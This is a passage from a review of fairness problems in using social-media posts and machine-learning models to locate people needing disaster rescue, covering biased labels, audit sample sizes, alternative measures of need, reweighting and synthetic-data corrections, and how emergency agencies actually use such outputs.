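Results from this type of test also depend on the second model. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, trained 22 models on each of three datasets, about law students, crime and insurance costs. They ranked the models by fairness, using several versions of the second model. Three simple versions produced nearly the same rankings. More flexible versions often produced different rankings, and on the insurance data one partly reversed the independence ranking (correlation −0.49). Mihunov and colleagues used one version and note that others might give different results.

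### When the correct answer is also biased

A more basic problem is that the audit used the number of online rescue requests as the correct answer. The model learned to predict that number, and the audit checked whether it did so evenly, so both left out people who needed rescue but could not ask for it.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 households in one district need rescue, and 10% of those post a request. In a poorer district, 250 of every 1,000 need rescue and 4% of those post. Both districts therefore have 10 requests per 1,000 households. A model that predicts 10 for both satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency, although two and a half times as many households per 1,000 need rescue in the poorer district.

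Mihunov and colleagues assume that vulnerable communities have more people who need rescue. If so, an independence ratio close to 1 is a warning sign, because it suggests that the model predicts similar request rates in places with different levels of need. They acknowledge that their data may be incomplete and call for research on how many people needed help but could not reach a volunteer.

Some of the same researchers found such a skew in the requests themselves. In *Mining Social Media for Improved Fairness*, Wang, Mihunov and Lam developed an index to identify block groups that were over- or underserved in sending rescue requests through social media during Harvey. Block groups with more young people, homeowners, vehicle owners, insured residents, educated residents and internet access tended to be overserved. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model can reproduce skewed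 data evenly across groups.

General definitions of bias often have the same gap. *Bias in AI systems*, a review, calls a system biased if at least one widely accepted measure, comparing predictions with the correct labels, shows a disparity between groups. A model trained and tested on skewed requests could pass every such measure. Taken literally, the definition would also count almost any imperfect model as biased where need differs between groups, because the measures then conflict and the model would fail at least one.

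### How a small gap in recall becomes a large gap in coverage

An audit of the model can miss most of the inequality because it covers only one of the steps between a household needing help and appearing on the responder's map. For example, two hypothetical neighborhoods, A and B, might each have 1,000 households in need of help.

| Step | Rate in A | Left in A | Rate in B | Left in B | A's rate divided by B's |
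|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts | 20% | 200 | 8% | 80 | 2.50 |
| The keyword search matches | 60% | 120 | 45% | 36 | 1.33 |
| The post has a usable location | 10% | 12 | 10% | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| The model finds the request | 80% | 9.6 | 70% | 2.5 | 1.14 |

About 9.6 cases from A and 2.5 from B reach the map, so coverage is 0.96% in A and 0.25% in B, a 3.8-fold difference. An auditor who compares the model's recall, which is 80% in A and 70% in B, finds only a 1.14-fold difference.

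If a developer raised the model's recall in B to 80%, the map would show 2.9 cases from B, and A's coverage would still be 3.3 times B's. If people in B posted as often as people in A, with nothing else changed, the map would show 6.3 cases from B, and A's coverage would be only 1.5 times B's.

An improvement that helps everyone equally can leave the inequality unchanged. If the share of posts with a usable location doubled to 20% in both neighborhoods, the map would show 19.2 cases from A and 5.0 from B. More people would get help in both, but A's coverage would still be 3.8 times B's.

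The example assumes one post per household and that the auditor knows how many households need help. In a real disaster, the auditor usually has only the posts that remain after the first three steps.

### Too few posts to test

The same losses leave the auditor with little data from the people most likely to be missing from the dataset. Neighborhood B has only three or four usable posts. If the model found three of four requests, its measured recall would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%.

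An auditor would need about 290 real requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 70% recall at the usual significance level. That would take about 80 neighborhoods like B. Pooling neighborhoods or disasters provides more posts but can hide a problem that affects only one of them. Splitting the posts by both income and language makes each group smaller.

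Testing many groups can produce false alarms. An auditor who makes 27 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect one or two apparent differences by chance, even if the model treats every group alike. Mihunov and colleagues calculated 27 ratios without margins of error, so the one deviation they found could be due to chance.

Auditors who lack test messages can write their own, as in a name-swap test. Guey and colleagues suggest that an agency use their method to test models on scenarios relevant to its own area before adopting one. Such tests can reveal whether a model treats similar messages unequally, but not how many people never sent a message.

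### Measuring need without social media

Each substitute for a complete list of people in need misses some people or places.

| Measure | What it records | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Requests for help as they happen | People without a working phone or who can't get through |
| City hotline and traffic app reports | Flooded streets, blocked drains | Places where residents report less, roads with few drivers |
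| Damage claims | Losses that people apply to have covered | People who don't apply, needs other than property |
| Household surveys | Needs that people never reported elsewhere | People whom the survey can't reach |
| Satellite images | The extent of visible flooding | Water hidden by trees and buildings |
| Flood-risk maps | Where planners expect flooding | Floods outside the mapped zones |

Emergency calls are the closest match to a request for rescue, but they can fail just when social media becomes important. During Hurricane Harvey, 911 was so overloaded that some calls could not get through, which is why many residents turned to social media. Comparing tweets with completed calls would leave out anyone who could not get through on either.

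City hotlines have their own inequalities. New York's 311 system, which residents use to report problems such as flooded streets, receives more than three million reports a year. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the difficulty of interpreting such data as the "benchmark problem": a neighborhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may not report them. The paper offers a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports alone. Repeat reports can help. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the tree is known to exist, so the time until someone else reports it indicates how readily people there report problems. This works less well for a family trapped in their house, because nobody else may have seen them.

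Another method uses reports from nearby areas to estimate what went unreported. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) models street flooding in New York after Hurricane Ida separately from the chance that residents report it, and in one version that chance varies with an area's demographics. An area with no reports can then be classed as probably flooded if the areas around it flooded, but this estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how floods spread and who reports them.

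Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness*, compared reports to 311 services and flood alerts from Waze, a navigation app, with federal damage claims. They studied Tropical Storm Imelda in Harris County in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in New York in 2021. Reports and claims did not match in areas where minority populations lived. More affected communities appeared when the team added 311 report categories such as drainage and sewers to the obvious flood categories, so part of the apparent lack of reports came from the researchers' choice of categories.

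Esparza and colleagues also found smaller mismatches between census tracts than between the smaller block groups. But the government published the claims only by tract, so they estimated the number in each block group from its land area. A large block group that was mostly parkland could therefore be assigned more claims than a small one full of apartments. Some of the mismatches between block groups may come from this estimate instead of from residents' reporting.

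Damage claims also measure the need for repairs, which differs from the need for rescue. A house can flood after its owners have left, while a person who depends on an oxygen machine may need rescue from an undamaged apartment that has lost power. Researchers can ask about such needs directly in surveys, but surveys come later and may miss people who moved away. Dargin and colleagues used an online panel, which missed people without internet access.

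Satellite images don't depend on anyone making a report, but they also have gaps. CleanTechnica's *Low-Income Communities Were The Hardest Hit By Hurricane Harvey* (2017) notes that trees and buildings hid some of the water, so flooding in central Houston was probably much worse than the satellite map showed. An auditor who relied on this map might conclude that posts from central Houston exaggerated the need there.

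Flood-risk maps can be just as misleading. In an analysis by Zou and colleagues, 41.38% of the Harvey rescue requests on Twitter came from zones of minimal flood risk. An auditor who assumed those zones were dry would have dismissed these requests.

Comparing posts with an outside measure, such as flood depth, can reveal possible need that a test on the posts alone would miss. When Mihunov and colleagues mapped flood depths from high-water marks, they found deep flooding but few rescue requests in Liberty, Montgomery and Waller Counties, outside Houston. Fewer people may have needed rescue there, but responders would have had good reason to check.

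The overlap between two incomplete lists can also give a rough idea of how much both missed. If the Twitter and volunteer lists from Harvey were independent samples of the addresses from which people requested rescue online, the total would be about 3,090 (962 × 1,229 / 383), and the combined list of 1,808 would contain about 59% of them. The real total was probably higher, because the volunteers took some of their addresses from social media, which increased the overlap. The calculation also leaves out everyone who had no way to ask for rescue online.

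### Reading area averages as facts about people

Twitter doesn't tell researchers a user's income or ethnicity, so most audits use the average characteristics of an area. Assuming that the people who post from an area match its average is an error that statisticians call the "ecological fallacy."

Comparing post counts by area can hide the underrepresentation of poorer households. Suppose that poorer households in need post 2% of the time and better-off households in need post 6% of the time. One area has 700 poorer and 300 better-off households, and all of them need rescue. The poorer households send 14 posts and the others 18, for a total of 32. A second area has 200 poorer and 800 better-off households, and half of each group needs rescue. The poorer households send 2 posts and the others 24, for a total of 26. An auditor might conclude from the poorer area's higher total that poor people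 are well represented, even though in both areas a poorer household in need is only a third as likely to post as a better-off one.

Mihunov and colleagues found that many requests for help during Hurricane Harvey came from vulnerable block groups where fewer people had smartphones or internet access. They suggest that people were often posting on behalf of elderly or disabled relatives. If so, the requests may show only that some residents without smartphones had a relative who could ask for them. Residents with no such relative would still be missing from the data.

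Mihunov and colleagues point out that most fairness research treats each case as a person, whereas each of their cases is an area and each group is a set of areas. A model could therefore pass a fairness test by treating rich and poor block groups equally, yet still miss poorer households within all of them. To detect this, an auditor would need data on individual households, for example from a survey asking whether they needed rescue, whether they posted, and whether anyone came.

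### The Wells–Du Bois protocol and Hurricane Ian

Some researchers review a model with a list of questions instead of a statistical test. *The Wells-Du Bois Protocol for Machine Learning Bias* (Monroe-White and Lecy, 2023) introduced one such list for research on nonprofit organizations, named after the journalist Ida B. Wells and the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. *FAIR2*, another framework for addressing discrimination, describes how prominent social scientists of Wells and Du Bois's era used census and prison data to make flawed claims linking race to crime.

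*Community Augmented Rapid-response to Events (CARE) Integrated Crisis Communication System* (Salley, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied the protocol to a system for the Georgia Department of Transportation. The system sorts tweets into five topics (news, power, traffic, weather and miscellaneous) and pairs them with Waze alerts within a mile. For the week after Hurricane Ian left Florida in 2022, it produced 2,566 pairs from 10,209 tweets and 15,913 alerts.

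The table summarizes the protocol's seven questions and the team's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the data omit or misclassify some groups? | The team reported the amount of data for each topic |
| Do the data reflect subjective decisions? | People labeled 1% of the training tweets, and software generated the topics |
| Could the model be biased by race, gender or class? | It did not use these characteristics |
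| Does it perform differently for different groups? | The team treated users of the platforms as one group |
| How does the team assess error and social effects? | It used cross-validation, and aims to improve the allocation of resources |
| Are the aims transparent? | The team documents the work and shares it with agencies and researchers |
| Could it have unintended consequences? | Attackers could use the map to target affected people with phishing messages |

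A broad review can reveal risks that a comparison of recall would miss, such as the chance that a map of people in need could also help criminals. Salley and colleagues have good reasons not to rely on statistics alone. Tweets come without demographic data, many fairness tests can't handle more than two categories, and a low bias score doesn't guarantee fair use.

Several answers do not settle the original question. The first treats topics such as "power" and "traffic" as the groups, although the question is about people. The second omits the team's own choices, including the number of topics and a list of 103 keywords drawn mainly from official glossaries. Leaving out race and class does not prevent bias, because location and writing style are often related to both.

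The question about performance comes closest to a fairness audit, but the team did not test it. The model's recall did vary by topic. On tweets about Ian, it was 92% for weather but only 49% for power, which includes outages. These figures are uncertain because they seem to measure agreement with software-generated labels. The team hand-labeled only about 1% of the tweets from three earlier storms and apparently none from Ian.

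The abstract of the journal version, *Assessing Community Needs in Disasters* (2024), describes the model as designed to mitigate bias using the protocol, but the fuller report cautions that the process does not guarantee an unbiased model. The team had a location for each tweet, so it could have labeled a sample from Hurricane Ian by hand and compared the model's recall between more and less vulnerable parts of Florida.

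## Weighting, borrowing and adding data to correct the skew

A team that knows its data under-represents some people can try to correct the imbalance by giving those people's posts more weight, borrowing posts from similar places, adding data that doesn't depend on posting, or having a language model write new posts. Researchers have tested all four, but they have rarely checked whether the methods would help responders find more people in need.

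### Post-stratification

Post-stratification weights data so that each group counts in proportion to its known share of the population. Each person in group g gets the weight

w = P / Q

where P is the group's share of the population and Q is its share of the sample. If rural residents make up 30% of the people affected by a flood and 5% of those who post, each rural poster gets a weight of 6 (30/5) and everyone else gets about 0.74 (70/95).

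Suppose two areas have the same number of households in need, but one sends 96 requests for help and the other sends 25. A team wants to know what share of households in need have a medical emergency. Emergencies account for 24 of the 96 requests and 15 of the 25, so the unweighted share is 32% (39 of 121). Giving each request from the first area a weight of 1 and each request from the second a weight of 3.84 (96/25) makes the areas count equally and raises the estimate to 42.5%.

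The weights also make the estimate less certain, because half of it now depends on 25 posts. The effective sample size measures this cost:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 192² / 464.64 ≈ 79

The 121 weighted posts are therefore about as informative as 79 equally weighted posts, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points instead of 9. If the second area had sent only five posts, each would need a weight of 19.2, and the effective sample size would fall to 19. An area with no posts cannot be weighted.

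These weights suit an average for the whole region, but not a map of need. They make the two areas' totals equal, so a map of the weighted posts would show equal need even if only one area had flooded. To compare areas, a team needs weights that don't depend on the number of requests. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) does this for phone location data by dividing each census tract's population by the number of its residents in the data. The table applies this method to three invented districts.

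| District | Residents | Regular Twitter users before the flood | Weight | Requests | Weighted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| South | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| East | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimates suggest that the North and South need equal help, although the North sent four times as many requests. But one more request from the South would raise its estimate by half, and the East appears to need no help.

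### When people who post differ from those who don't

Weighting assumes that the people in a group who post resemble those in the same group who don't. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for surveying social media users with language models, relies on a version of this assumption, which statisticians call "ignorability." For a map of need, it means that needing help must not change a person's chance of posting:

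P(posts | needs help, group) = P(posts | group)

A flood can easily break this condition. Suppose that half of the 1,000 households in a poor district flood and lose power. If 2% of the flooded households post and 6% of the dry ones do, there will be 10 posts from flooded homes and 30 from dry ones. Giving all 40 posts more weight increases the district's share of the data, but an estimate based on them would still be that only a quarter of its homes flooded.

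The team also has to know the makeup of the population. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes this requirement when it uses the method to estimate how much of the web is written by AI. A census shows who normally lives in a district, but not who stayed after an evacuation order. *Social Media for Population Mapping* (2026) combines counts of Facebook users with socioeconomic data to estimate populations in near real time. These estimates have sizable uncertainties, which would carry over to any weights based on them.

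A team also can't assume that the poorest people are the ones missing. *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) compared phone records from Santiago, Chile, with the census. The highest-income group made up 31.1% of the population but only 14.4% of the phone users, so it needed a weight of about 2.2. Giving extra weight to poorer users without checking would have made the imbalance worse.

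Both *PoSSUM* and the Santiago study use an extension called multilevel regression with post-stratification. Researchers fit a regression to estimate how the outcome varies with characteristics such as age, income and location. They use it to predict the outcome for every group, then weight the predictions by population. This can produce an estimate even for an area with no posts, but only from data on other areas. The estimate could suggest that a low-lying district with many older residents probably needs help, but it could not show that the district's levee had broken.

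### Inferring who posted

A team that wants to weight Twitter users by age or income first has to infer those characteristics. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built M3, a model that works in 32 languages common in Europe. It uses a profile's picture, name, username and biography, but not its tweets, to predict the user's gender, which of four age brackets the user falls in, and whether the account belongs to an organization. Identifying organizations matters in a disaster because a count of local accounts could otherwise include newsrooms and agencies as residents.

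The team then compared the inferred number of users in each group and region with census counts to estimate the chance that a member of that group appears on Twitter. If 2% of the women over 40 in a region appear there, each of them represents 50 women. In tests across European regions, this weighting significantly reduced the error in population estimates. The tests show that the method can estimate how many people live in a place, which is easier than estimating how many need help.

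M3 can't correct for income or education, because few censuses publish the figures it would need. Age is also hard to judge from a profile. When people labeled profiles for the project, their agreement was 0.57 for age and 0.81 for gender, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Newer models that accept both text and images may do better, but tests can overstate their accuracy. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) built a benchmark partly by searching for people who had posted about their own birthdays. The paper included only users who wrote mostly in English and seemed to live in the United States, and replaced anyone whose age, gender or ethnicity was ambiguous. A high score on this benchmark would be weak evidence that a model works for users who have no photo and write in Haitian Creole.

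### Why weighting can make estimates worse

Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested whether weighting improves estimates. They used English tweets from 6.06 million users in 2,041 US counties, and inferred each user's age, gender, income and education from the language of their tweets. They weighted the users to match the census, then used each county's weighted language to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. If weighting made the users more representative, the predictions should have improved.

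| Characteristics used for weighting | Average correlation between predicted and actual figures |
|---|---|
| None | 0.640 |
| Age | 0.487 |
| Gender | 0.641 |
| Income | 0.599 |
| Education | 0.648 |
| All four | 0.541 |

Only weighting by education helped noticeably, and weighting by age made the results much worse. The result for all four characteristics comes from raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats until they match all four.

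Giorgi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the inferred demographics, which cluster too closely around the average of the inference models' training data. In the typical county, the estimated median income of Twitter users was $36,437, compared with $48,280 for all residents. But national surveys by the Pew Research Center imply a median of about $58,660 for Twitter users. The estimates therefore made Twitter users look poorer than the population when they were probably richer, so weighting by income would have given more weight to people already over-represented.

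Small groups caused the rest of the trouble. If a group makes up 20% of a county but only two of its 100 Twitter users, each of the two gets a weight of 10, and a joke from one of them can change the county's result. The team tried three remedies:

- **Redistribution** shifts the inferred ages and incomes so that their national distribution matches Pew's figures.
- **Adaptive binning** merges neighboring groups, such as two income brackets, until each has a minimum number of users.
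- **Informed smoothing** calculates the weights as if the county had k additional users who matched the census. With k set to 10, the weight of 10 in the example falls to 5.5.

Redistribution reduced the loss in accuracy, but the predictions were still no better than those made without weighting. Combining it with a minimum of 50 users per income group raised the average correlation to 0.674. With the best settings for each outcome, the share of variation explained rose by an average of 17.8%, with the largest gain (53%) for life satisfaction. The team chose these settings using the same scores it reported, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

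The remedies for sparse groups work by correcting less of the skew. If a county has too few users in its lowest income bracket, adaptive binning merges them with slightly richer users, so the poorest people no longer get a weight of their own. The study also left out counties with fewer than 100 active users. It used more than five years of tweets to predict health figures that change over years. A responder has a few hours of posts from a much smaller area, so sparse groups would be a worse problem.

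### Weighting tweets by terrain

A team can avoid inferring demographics by weighting posts according to the land they come from. In *Mitigation of Spatial Bias in Social Media Data for Disaster Relief*, a master's thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Dhakal (2025) tried this with geotagged tweets from New York City during Hurricane Sandy. The method uses four environmental measures: building density, elevation, distance to the shoreline, and a satellite index that distinguishes water from land.

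Correcting for elevation alone would be ordinary post-stratification. If 40% of a city lay on low ground and 10% of the tweets came from there, those tweets would need a weight of 4. But a weight that corrects for elevation can worsen the match for building density, so Dhakal used software to search for the set of weights that best fitted all four measures.

Dhakal compared two ways of searching for weights. A genetic algorithm creates many sets of weights, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the match. Gradient descent did significantly better, raising the overall similarity score from 0.679 to 0.895 and the score for the water index from 0.605 to 0.948. The weighted maps identified affected areas better than the unweighted ones and agreed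 closely with official flood data from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

The higher similarity scores are weak evidence of better disaster maps, because the software adjusted the weights to raise those scores. The comparison with FEMA's data is more relevant, but floods usually occur on low ground near the shore, so giving more weight to tweets from such places could make a map resemble the flood whatever the tweets were about. Applying the same method to ordinary tweets from the week before Sandy could test this. If that map also matched the flood, the terrain would explain the agreement better than the residents' reports would.

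The method also makes the tweets representative of the city's land instead of its people. Tweets from one low-lying neighborhood can stand in for another that has none, even if the second has more older residents or no working phones.

### Borrowing posts from similar cities

Another approach uses posts from well-represented cities to train models for places with few posts of their own. *Bridging the Urban Divide* tried this with 28,267 tweets from 29 Californian communities during the January 2025 wildfires. The model labels each tweet as negative, neutral or positive, so it estimates mood and doesn't look for requests for help. The method has four steps:

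1. Train a general model on the text of tweets and on daily counts of trips in each tweet's city, taken from phone location data.
2. Use socioeconomic and wildfire-risk data from 938 Californian cities to learn which cities resemble one another.
3. For each city, add labeled tweets from the most similar cities to its own.
4. Retrain the final parts of the model on this combined set.

Each of a city's own tweets has a weight of 1. Tweets borrowed from another city get a smaller weight that depends on how similar the two cities are, and the weights of the other cities add up to 1. However, each city's weight applies to every tweet borrowed from it, so the borrowed tweets can together outweigh the city's own. If a town has 11 tweets and borrows 100 from each of three similar cities, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the borrowed tweets have a total weight of 100. The town's own tweets then make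 up only about a tenth of the total weight in a model meant to be adapted to that town.

*Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with the same two lead authors as the earlier paper. It repeats the Californian results and adds 40,880 posts from Florida during Hurricane Helene in 2024. The table shows the F1 scores, averaged over the three labels.

| Model | California | Florida |
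|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.278 | 0.730 |
| Text, with borrowing | 0.397 | 0.727 |
| Text and movement | 0.555 | 0.748 |
| Text and movement, with borrowing | 0.592 | 0.762 |
| Mistral, a general language model | 0.511 | 0.736 |

The improvement over the text-only model in California means little, because that model's accuracy, recall and F1 are exactly what a program would get by giving every tweet the same label. Comparing the two models that use movement data is fairer. The published accuracy figures are consistent with test sets of 742 tweets in California and 500 in Florida. If those were the sizes, borrowing and retraining led to a net gain of 13 correct labels in California and five in Florida.

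The gains also did not extend to negative tweets, which are the most likely to report trouble. On those from California, the full model had an F1 of 0.440, compared with 0.479 for the version without borrowing and 0.538 for Mistral. *Bridging the Urban Divide* nevertheless describes the full model as the strongest in every category, a claim that Ma and colleagues drop. The two papers report identical scores but name different suppliers of the Californian movement data, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

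### What borrowed posts can get wrong

Borrowing greatly changed the apparent mood of small cities. In Tulare, a farming city, the share of negative tweets in the training data fell from 54.55% to 25.97%, which is consistent with 6 of 11 tweets before borrowing and 20 of 77 afterward. In Merced, the share of positive tweets rose from 0% to 34%, all of them from elsewhere. *Bridging the Urban Divide* presents the more balanced data as fairer, but if most people in Tulare really were distressed, the borrowed tweets would train the model to underestimate distress there.

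Neither paper tests whether borrowed posts mislead the model when local usage differs between cities. The method matches cities by their social conditions and hazards, not by how their residents write. Chico is near Paradise, a town that a wildfire largely destroyed in 2018. "Thinking about Paradise tonight" could express grief in Chico, but training on tweets borrowed from a beach city could lead the model to treat "paradise" as a cheerful word. The original sample had no negative tweets from Chico to correct this.

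The design limits the risk somewhat. The part of the model that represents words stays fixed during the final retraining, so borrowed tweets can change only how the model turns those representations into labels. For the same reason, they can't add a dialect that the representations don't already cover.

Researchers could test the effect of borrowing in a city with many labeled tweets by hiding all but a few of them from the model. They could then train it with and without borrowed tweets and compare its errors on the hidden tweets that contain local names, dialect or Spanish.

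Ma and colleagues use movement data to link what people write to what they do. In Altadena, where the Eaton Fire burned, their model's estimates of mood explained 60.6% of the variation in movement, compared with 55.1% for the text-only model. They acknowledge that this does not independently confirm the estimates, because movement was one of the model's inputs. The relationship also reversed between disasters, with more movement accompanying more positive posts in California but more negative ones in Tampa, Jacksonville and Ocala. The team discarded routes with fewer than five recorded trips, which probably removed a larger share of the data from sparsely populated places.

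Ma and colleagues say plainly that borrowing can't recover the views of residents who are absent from the platform.

### Combining posts with buildings, elevation and rainfall

Data about the physical world can help researchers use one person's report to identify neighbors who were also affected but never posted. Zou and colleagues combined the Harvey rescue requests with maps of building outlines, elevation and rainfall. For each building, their software finds the nearest request and compares the two sites. If a family asks for rescue from a house at 10 meters above sea level, a nearby house at 9 meters with the same rainfall has probably flooded too.

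The published formula does the opposite. It labels a building as flooded if its elevation plus rainfall is at least as high as the same sum for the nearest request, so a house at 12 meters would count as flooded and one at 9 meters would not. Reversing the inequality would correct the treatment of elevation, but then heavier rain would make a building less likely to count as flooded. Keeping the inequality and subtracting elevation from rainfall would treat both correctly. The formula is probably a misprint, since the results agreed well with official damage reports.

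Even the corrected rule would be crude, because water can collect behind a highway embankment or arrive from a river far upstream, regardless of how much rain fell on the house. The estimates were also better near places where people had asked for rescue or reported damage. In a district with no posts, they would have to be based on a distant request, which may concern a different creek.

Zou and colleagues report that the model revealed communities that official damage reports had overlooked, including the rural ones mentioned earlier. Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018) describes a separate study of Harvey, in which FEMA's estimates missed 46% of the damage reports from Twitter.

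Such disagreements are good reasons to check a place, but they don't prove that the model is right. Zou and colleagues treat agreement with the official reports as evidence of accuracy, and disagreement as evidence that the reports missed something. It would take a third source, such as a door-to-door inspection, to tell a discovery from a false alarm. The rural finding is more convincing than most because residents there had reported damage themselves, but this also means it doesn't show that the method can find a community where nobody posted.

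### Synthetic posts

A language model can write posts for places and situations that real datasets lack. In *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets*, Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto generated tweets about six earthquakes, including those in Nepal in 2015 and Haiti in 2021. A small Google model writes each tweet to match a given place and level of damage. Software then checks that the tweet contains the place name, that its damage level matches that of the five most similar real tweets, and that it isn't too similar to tweets already accepted. If a tweet fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again.

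The team found that the synthetic tweets reflected their assigned labels and could be used to test software that locates posts or rates damage. They could help where a disaster has too few labeled posts for an audit, but they would not remove the skew. The team took the combinations of place and damage from real tweets, so a village that nobody tweeted about would get no synthetic tweets.

The checks also favor familiar language. A misspelled place name or local nickname fails the first check, although these names are the hardest for geoparsers to handle. A report worded unlike any real tweet may fail the second, because the software estimates its damage level from the most similar real tweets. Software could therefore score better on the synthetic tweets than on posts from people the original collection missed.

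Larger models also have trouble producing natural-sounding text. *Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o's first synthetic disaster tweets were repetitive and robotic. The tweets improved when the prompt named a real disaster, such as the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. Naming the disaster may help less for a flood in a district that rarely appears in the model's training data.

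Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest avoiding the dependence on real tweets by generating synthetic ones, with places and damage levels taken from a disaster simulator. A simulated earthquake could damage every village in a region, and the resulting tweets would test whether a geoparser recognizes all the names. Residents could write or correct some of the tweets to add local wording. But synthetic posts contain no information about a real emergency, so they should be used only for training and testing and kept off responders' maps.

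### Which loss each method can repair

| Method | What it needs | What it can repair | What it leaves missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Known population shares, and the group or area of each poster | Averages distorted by unequal posting between groups | Groups with no posts, and people unlike the posters in their group |
| Weighting by terrain | Coordinates and environmental maps | Too few posts from some kinds of land | Differences between people on similar land |
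| Borrowing from similar cities | Labeled posts from both places, and data for matching them | A shortage of local training examples | Local language, and residents who don't post |
| Adding physical data | At least one accurately located post nearby, and detailed maps | Flooded homes whose residents didn't post | Areas far from any post, and needs unrelated to flooding |
| Synthetic posts | Realistic places, needs and wording | Gaps in training and test sets | All information about the current disaster |

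None of these methods recovers posts that the keyword search missed. Recovering those requires a broader search. Debiased embeddings address a different problem, a model's uneven treatment of place names, while drop-off detection looks for places where people have stopped posting.

Weighting also doesn't show boat crews where to go. In the earlier example of two neighborhoods with 1,000 households in need, about 9.6 cases from A and 2.5 from B reached the map. A weight of 3.84 would make B's total equal A's, and a manager might then send B as many boats. The crews would still have only two or three addresses to visit there. Combining those addresses with elevation and building data could help identify neighboring houses to check, provided that people in B needed help because of flooding.

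## What responders do with the output, and the safeguards proposed

A biased model can change who gets help only if someone acts on its output. Emergency agencies use social media every day, but mainly to publish information. Language models that sort posts for responders are still mostly research projects.

### Live use, trials and prototypes

Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, analyzed 153 survey responses from emergency professionals, 47% of them in the United States and 36% in Portugal. More than 75% said their agency used social media at least weekly. Public communication was the most common purpose, making up about a third of the answers. Only 24% listed monitoring posts during an incident, and fewer than 20% listed continuous monitoring. Many used general dashboards such as Hootsuite or TweetDeck.

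The survey ran from March to September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how agencies use large language models now. More recent accounts suggest slow adoption. Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that emergency managers still needed systems combining real-time data, maps and AI tools. Much of their information was on paper or shared in conversation. According to *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*, most early warning systems in use have not fully integrated AI. StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* describes a project that is still identifying which existing tools could help.

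The table separates real use from research.

| Example | Status | Role of posts |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA watch centers | Official procedure, announced in 2016 | Staff search by keyword and can pass on life-threatening cases |
| VOST Portugal, 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria | Live use | Volunteers locate requests for help |
| Volunteers in Montgomery County, Maryland, Hurricane Dorian, 2019 | Live use with a research institute | Volunteers gather and verify information, and software processes it |
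| CrisisSense-LLM | Prototype, never deployed in an active disaster | A language model labels tweets |
| CLARKE | Staff from 63 agencies trained | None, because it rates damage to buildings from drone images |

The Department of Homeland Security's *Operational Use of Publicly Available Social Media Internet Sources for Situational Awareness* (2016) describes the FEMA procedure, which the agency may have changed since. Staff search by keyword or hashtag, so they can miss the same posts that researchers miss. They generally don't interact with users, so they would not ask someone stranded on a roof for an address. Nextgov's *FEMA tunes into social media for operations* (2016) reported that the program was not meant to be a virtual 911.

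Purohit and colleagues describe the two volunteer projects but don't report how many people the projects helped or missed. The figure for CLARKE comes from Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). An agency that has trained on a tool may not have used it in a disaster. No published account seems to describe an agency that relies on a large language model to decide where to send rescuers based on social media posts.

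### From a skewed map to unequal help

Most professionals in the survey found social media very valuable for judging a disaster's extent and impact, and for learning what other agencies were doing. They found it less valuable for working out what victims needed. A skewed map may therefore first affect where an agency looks, before it decides what to send.

Responders also have emergency calls, reports from crews and official data. One interviewee said that state agencies had to confirm information from social media before displaying it. Trained local volunteers took photos, which fire departments passed to the transportation department. If such sources cover a neighborhood well, a lack of posts from it may do little harm. But responders may have no information about the neighborhood if an outage has also cut off phone calls.

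Confirming reports is sensible, but waiting for more posts can widen the gap between places that post often and places that post rarely. For example, two streets might each have 20 households that need rescue. Each household has a 10% chance of producing a usable post on the first street and a 4% chance on the second, independently of its neighbors. If one post is enough to send a crew, the first street has an 88% chance of getting one and the second has a 56% chance. If responders wait for a second post, the chances fall to 61% and 19%. A phone call or a visit from a nearby crew could confirm the first post without widening the gap.

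Attention to a place can also generate more data about it. Suppose two districts have equal need, but one has 60 reports and the other has 40. An agency sends ten inspectors, who each file ten more reports. If the agency divides the inspectors in proportion to the existing reports, the first district still has 60% of the total, so the error persists. If the agency sends them all to the first district, that district's share rises to 80%, which makes the original choice look correct.

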